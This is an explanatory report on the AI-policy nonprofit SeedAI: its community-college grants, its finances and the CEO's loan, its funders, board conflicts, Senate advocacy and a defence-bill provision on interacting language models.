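SeedAI also gave small grants to students and clubs at community colleges, historically Black colleges and other institutions that serve minority students. According to Wilson, it had distributed more than $90,000 across nine institutions by September 2024. Maciel's article independently supports some of this. John Sicklick, an assistant professor of cybersecurity at Long Beach, told her that SeedAI had given the college's cybersecurity club $2,500 the year before for training and resources.

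Wilson described the grants as a pilot and said they were not a long-term way to meet students' needs nationally. His testimony gives the amount spent but not the number of students who benefited or what they achieved. SeedAI was already shifting towards national groups of colleges that could reach more people.

The most important of these was the National Applied Artificial Intelligence Consortium, which helps community colleges teach practical AI skills. Carson told the Senate in October 2023 that SeedAI was creating a consortium that would include Houston Community College, Miami Dade College and the Maricopa colleges in Arizona. Those three institutions founded the consortium in 2024, and each received a SeedAI microgrant that year. But Wilson credited Miami Dade with launching it and called SeedAI a partner. The NSF provided $2.8 million to establish it at Miami Dade, far more than the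 total for SeedAI's microgrant programme.

SeedAI may have helped bring the colleges together, but the colleges and the NSF turned the idea into a lasting programme. In October 2025 the National Applied AI Consortium announced another $2 million from Google.org and said it had reached 31,000 students in its first year. That figure does not measure skills or employment. In May 2026 the consortium was preparing summer training and had expanded its work to high school teachers.

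SeedAI's role in Tulsa's federally funded technology hub grew out of its partnership with Black Tech Street and included helping to organise projects that would benefit local people. Wilson saw the hub and the college consortium as the "last-mile" parts of the NAIRR, which would carry research into communities that could use it. He testified soon after the hub won its grant, so he was describing plans rather than results.

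Wilson had himself attended the kind of college programme that SeedAI was trying to support. He grew up in Kankakee, Illinois, and lost his oil and gas job in Houston during the COVID-19 pandemic. In autumn 2020 he enrolled in Houston Community College's AI programme. He became president of its computer science club, helped start an AI conference and won a national competition run by Intel. He was the first person in Texas to earn an associate degree, normally a two-year qualification, in applied AI.

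He joined SeedAI in 2023 and became its grassroots programme manager. His example supports SeedAI's belief in community colleges, but it is not evidence of what SeedAI's programmes achieved, because he started his degree a year before SeedAI existed. In his testimony, he asked senators to look for ways to remove unnecessary degree requirements from entry-level AI jobs, many of which required a four-year degree and so ruled out people with a qualification like his.

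## Money, staff and federal policy work, 2023 to 2026

SeedAI hired Wilson in 2023, the year its revenue rose sevenfold. The tax returns that Siviq reproduces cover SeedAI's first four years:

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Surplus or deficit | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $87,380 | $14,717 | $72,663 | $72,663 |
| 2022 | $203,000 | $252,501 | −$49,501 | $23,162 |
| 2023 | $1,486,325 | $1,881,027 | −$394,702 | −$371,539 |
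| 2024 | $2,586,716 | $2,338,182 | $248,534 | −$123,005 |

By June 2026 the latest return on Siviq was still the one for 2024.

In 2023, the year of the DEF CON test, SeedAI spent $124,827 on pay and payroll taxes, or 7% of its spending. In 2024 it spent $826,137 on them, or 35%. It employed seven people at some point that year, and only Carson, who earned $190,000, made more than $100,000. SeedAI also spent $657,527 on contractors and $389,056 on events.

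Carson covered most of the 2023 deficit by lending SeedAI his own money. At the end of 2022, SeedAI owed a total of $33,524. A year later it owed Carson alone $405,283, so at least $371,000 of that debt dates from 2023. SeedAI listed the loan's purpose as "capital".

By the end of 2024 the loan balance was $411,669. SeedAI had net assets of minus $123,005, which would have been $288,664 without this debt. It had $250,548 in cash, too little to repay him in full. It listed no other loans and recorded $20,386 in interest for the year, about 5% of what it had owed him at the start of the year.

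### Donors and grants

The public support test in SeedAI's 2024 tax return roughly measures how much it depended on large donors. A charity of its type normally needs to get at least a third of its support from the public to pass. Each donor's gifts count as public support only up to 2% of the charity's total support, but gifts from governments and other publicly supported charities count in full.

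From 2021 to 2024 SeedAI received $4,346,041 in contributions, so the 2% threshold was $86,921. Subtracting the $1,710,395 in gifts above that threshold left $2,635,646, or 61%, as public support. SeedAI would have passed the public support test easily, but it was still in its grace period.

The large donors gave more than the $1,710,395, because the first $86,921 from each still counted as public support. Together they must have given at least $1,797,316, or 41% of all contributions. The true share could be higher, since the subtraction leaves out large gifts from other public charities.

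Two large grants to SeedAI are on record outside its tax returns. Good Ventures, a foundation that funds many of the grants recommended by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, lists one of them, $1.5 million for SeedAI's AI policy work. The grant was meant to help SeedAI hire senior operations staff, hold events and form a "policy shop" to develop proposals and answer requests from policymakers. Carson had founded SeedAI partly to answer such requests.

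Good Ventures gives no date for the grant. If Good Ventures paid the full amount directly before 2025, it would account for $1.41 million of the $1.71 million that SeedAI subtracted.

The second grant was $1,610,178 in March 2025, according to Open Philanthropy's *SeedAI* (2025). This equalled 62% of SeedAI's 2024 revenue. The grant was for general support, including policy work on testing and evaluating AI. It also covered "differential development", which means speeding up technologies that reduce risks or help society withstand them. Open Philanthropy made both grants under its programme on potential risks from advanced AI, whereas SeedAI usually described its purpose to the public as widening access.

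SeedAI's own grants are harder to trace. It reported $37,500 in grants to US organisations for 2024, but Wilson told the Senate that its microgrants had totalled more than $90,000 since the programme began, as of September 2024. Grants made in 2023 don't explain the gap, because SeedAI's spending totals for that year rule out any.

SeedAI may have recorded some of the support under other headings, such as events or contractors, if it paid students' expenses directly. It also reported that no organisation received more than $5,000 in 2024, so the $37,500 must have gone to at least eight organisations. Wilson's figures average about $10,000 for each of nine institutions, so he may have counted several payments to the same college, or help that went straight to its students.

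### The board and its independence

By 2024 the board had six members. Tiffany Moore, Kellee Wicker and Tyrance Billingsley, the founder of Black Tech Street, had joined Carson, Clark and Tews. All except Carson were unpaid and reported working an average of one hour a week.

SeedAI counted those five as independent. On a Form 990, this roughly means that the charity doesn't pay them for their work and they have no significant financial dealings with it. A director who meets that definition can still work for a company with a large stake in the charity's policy proposals.

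*What Leaders Are Saying About the American Science Acceleration Project (ASAP)*, a collection of endorsements from Senator Heinrich's office, lists Clark as co-founder and head of policy at Anthropic. His job is to represent one AI developer in the debates that SeedAI tries to inform on everyone's behalf. He also brings knowledge that few small nonprofits could afford to pay for.

Carson left Nvidia to be impartial. Clark's seat on the board makes it harder for SeedAI to show that it is, especially when it advises Congress on how outsiders should audit AI developers. No public record shows that Clark changed a SeedAI position to suit Anthropic, and he has one of the board's six votes.

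Billingsley's board seat gives a vote to someone from one of the communities that SeedAI believes should help to shape AI. But his own organisation, Black Tech Street, has been one of SeedAI's closest partners, so he helps to oversee an organisation that decides how much effort to put into projects with his. SeedAI reported no grants to board members or their relatives in 2024, and no business dealings with them that it had to disclose.

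Carson was chief executive, a board member, the keeper of the financial records and SeedAI's main creditor. The board had approved his loan, which had a written agreement and was not in default. SeedAI also reported several general safeguards:

- an independent audit of its accounts, overseen by a committee
- a conflict-of-interest policy, with yearly disclosures and regular monitoring
- a policy to protect whistleblowers
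- a review of the tax return by the board before filing

SeedAI did not report using the usual process for setting a chief executive's pay, in which independent people compare salaries elsewhere and record their reasons. To enforce its conflict-of-interest policy, it had staff, vendors and collaborators sign a non-disclosure agreement with a passage on conflicts.

Outsiders cannot easily check how well this works. In 2021 SeedAI said its governing documents, conflict policy and financial statements were available on request, but in 2024 it answered the same question with "No documents available to the public". Outsiders would therefore have to rely on SeedAI's own account of whether Clark must leave the room when the board discusses AI developers. Charity Navigator gives SeedAI full marks for having an audit committee but none on two other measures, because it has a loan from an officer and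 does not post its tax return on its website.

### Advice to the Senate and the 2024 workforce bills

In October 2023 Carson took part in the second AI Insight Forum, one of a series of closed meetings where senators questioned people from industry, research and civil society. He proposed full funding for the NAIRR and a "National AI Advisory Committee 2.0". The existing committee advised the president. Carson wanted the new one to include more people from the communities that AI would affect, and to help rule-makers and researchers learn from each other.

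Carson expected outside auditors, who were only beginning to organise as a profession, to do much of the work of understanding advanced systems. The committee would help this profession develop. It would also combine the auditors' findings with developers' disclosures and the government's own findings, in a form regulators could use. He thought rules based on this evidence would be easier to put into practice.

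He also suggested that government agencies, research institutions and AI companies could use the NAIRR to exchange information confidentially. A developer might reveal a weakness there that it would not want rivals or attackers to know about. If a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, were too dangerous to publish, approved researchers could study the model inside the NAIRR. They could look, for example, at how easily someone might retrain it to remove its safeguards.

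Carson did not say in these proposals who would choose or pay the auditors, or whether developers would have to give them access. Confidential sharing could help the government learn about faults sooner, but the public might never find out which company's product had them, as had just happened with the DEF CON data. That is in tension with his aim of giving the public a larger part in decisions.

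Public testing was his partial answer to that problem. He hoped that red-teaming across the country would lead to public leaderboards ranking models by how well they addressed Americans' concerns about safety and values, so that open-source developers would compete on those points.

A year later SeedAI was backing specific workforce legislation. In his testimony, Wilson supported the CREATE AI Act and two bipartisan House bills. The Expanding AI Voices Act would have enlarged an NSF programme that helps historically Black colleges, tribal colleges and other minority-serving institutions build AI research and teaching. The Workforce for AI Trust Act was meant to train people from many disciplines to develop and use AI systems that are safe, fair and transparent. Neither House bill became law before that Congress ended in January 2025.

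SeedAI reported no lobbying in 2024, although Wilson had asked senators to pass three named bills. He did so in testimony at the subcommittee's invitation, and tax law generally does not treat testimony as lobbying when a committee has requested it in writing.

### The defence-bill provision

Carson's most detailed claim of influence on federal policy concerns the National Defense Authorization Act, the law that sets out what the US military may do. Congress passes it every year, so people with smaller proposals try to attach them to it. Carson made the claim in February 2025, in his five-minute talk on how the US government carries out policy.

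The idea came from his discussions around 2017 about early language models, which developers were starting to use to sort data streams and recommend decisions. He and a colleague chose a military setting because skilled opponents would try to disrupt the system in every way they could. The question eventually became what could go wrong when several language models interact in systems that advise commanders. Each model might be safe by itself but still contribute to a failure when its output becomes another model's input.

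They first wanted to give the task to DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, and Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, took up the amendment. By Carson's account, it nearly passed, but DARPA objected. He learned that the agency preferred to choose its own research subjects. A second attempt also failed.

In the third year he and his allies directed the provision to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office instead, and it passed. The office then had up to a year to consider the question and write a report. Carson later heard that DARPA had already started a programme on the subject, and he credited this "in large part" to the three years of pressure.

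He put the bill's passage after the Insight Forums and "a year and change" before his talk, which fits the defence act that became law on 22 December 2023. But the forums began that September, when the House and the Senate had each already passed a version of the bill, so they could have influenced only the final negotiations.

The three-year campaign is harder to date. If the third attempt was in 2023 and the attempts were in consecutive years, the first was in 2021. But Carson also said the idea baffled members of Congress in 2017 and 2018. He may have merged an early effort with a later one, or left out the years in between.

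His claim about DARPA is weaker. He did not name the programme or the section of the act, and he said nobody had told him DARPA was working on the question. DARPA may have remembered the amendment it had opposed, but language models improved enormously over the same period, and it could easily have taken up the question on its own.

Carson concluded from the experience that a proposal should be limited to a narrow question that a particular office can answer, and that its supporters should start years before the need is obvious, because an agency may spend six months or a year studying the matter before it acts. He contrasted this approach with SB 1047, a broad California bill on AI safety that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had fought. In his view, governments find it much harder to set up something new once an industry is active in the field.

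### Scientific discovery and the return of the regional forums

In 2025 SeedAI gave more attention to the use of AI in science. It endorsed the American Science Acceleration Project, an initiative of Senators Martin Heinrich (D-New Mexico) and Mike Rounds (R-South Dakota), who had led the Insight Forums with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and Senator Todd Young. The project aims to make American science ten times faster by 2030, according to *American Science Acceleration Project (ASAP)*, from Heinrich's office.

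The plan calls for the world's largest collection of scientific data and largest supply of advanced computing for researchers. It also proposes AI assistants that take over routine laboratory tasks, and more collaboration between disciplines. The plan includes much of what SeedAI had wanted from the NAIRR. The senators also want simpler regulation and automated testing, so that vaccines and treatments reach patients in weeks or months instead of years. They promise to exceed current safety standards, but the outline does not explain how.

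SeedAI was one of about 80 endorsers, including Anthropic, Black Tech Street, the University of Florida and most of the large AI companies. Its endorsement therefore shows that it agreed with the project, but not that it helped design it. The senators asked the public for proposals, inviting researchers, businesses and government agencies to suggest new resources and identify obstacles to remove, according to *Heinrich, Rounds Seeking Public Input on Initiative to Accelerate Advancements*, from Senator Heinrich's office.

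SeedAI also recruited for this kind of work through *Policy Fellow*, an undated job advertisement offering a stipend for four months to a year of full-time research and writing under Josh New, the policy director. Scientific discovery came first in its list of subjects, ahead of AI ethics and safety. Applicants needed a finished or nearly finished graduate degree, or at least five years of policy experience. This is slightly at odds with Wilson's appeal to senators about degree requirements, although SeedAI accepted experience instead.

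Carson's recent interviews focus on the institutions behind AI policy. In March 2026 he and Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, discussed research funding, public computing, immigration and technical expertise in Congress on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast published by Lawfare (Frazier, Watney and Carson, 2026). Lawfare's summary suggests that many failures in governing AI may come from weak institutions rather than bad intentions. Carson had held much the same view since his years at Nvidia.

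He has also changed how he talks about China. His 2022 column with McCaul presented regional investment partly as a way to compete with it. In *The Path to Enduring AI Leadership*, an undated interview for the data centre builder Compass Datacenters, he argued that lasting leadership depends less on beating a rival than on making technology that people find useful. He said even the most advanced AI would "unquestionably fail" if it did not meet real needs, and called for "a new era of discovery" drawing on talent from the whole country.

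In 2026 SeedAI brought back AI Across America. The *AI Across America* site announced a one-day forum in Birmingham, Alabama, for 14 October, and has pages for Atlanta, Baton Rouge, Nashville, Oxford and Salt Lake City. The Birmingham partners included the University of Alabama, the University of Alabama at Birmingham, a state economic development group and local AI associations.

The Birmingham programme was more specific than those of the 2022 forums. Sessions covered where AI was already speeding up research in Alabama's laboratories, how the state could turn research money into economic benefits, and what was needed to keep AI companies there. Others covered state and city rules for AI, access to Alabama's computing facilities, and what communities gain from data centres built nearby. The last two subjects relate to Carson's original concern about who benefits from expensive infrastructure.

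### How SeedAI's description of itself changed

SeedAI has described its purpose in several ways:

- **2021:** to create AI resources and training centres across the country and build a more diverse workforce.
- **October 2023:** to "democratize access" to AI and jobs, and give communities a say in how companies develop and use the technology.
- **September 2024:** to design policies, programmes and tools with policymakers, scientists and companies so that AI benefits all Americans.
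- **The fellowship advertisement:** to make AI skills more accessible, build regional capacity and research infrastructure, and bring scientific discovery into policy debates in Washington.

An undated profile of Carson from the Wilson Center, a policy institute in Washington, is close to the first of these. It describes SeedAI as helping communities get the resources they need to engage with AI. In 2026 the business directory ZoomInfo described SeedAI as promoting AI literacy and adoption, mainly by educating government officials. ZoomInfo does not attribute this wording to SeedAI, so it is weak evidence of an official change.

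Public participation became more prominent after ChatGPT's release, and policy then became the most prominent. The phrase "all Americans" replaced the explicit aim of a more diverse workforce, at least in the short descriptions. Wilson was already using the newer wording in September 2024, so the change of administration in January 2025 cannot have caused it. Much of his testimony was still about students from underrepresented groups.

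SeedAI has not publicly explained these changes. Its policy work grew partly because the Good Ventures grant paid for a policy team, but neither that grant nor the March 2025 grant mentions the mission statement.
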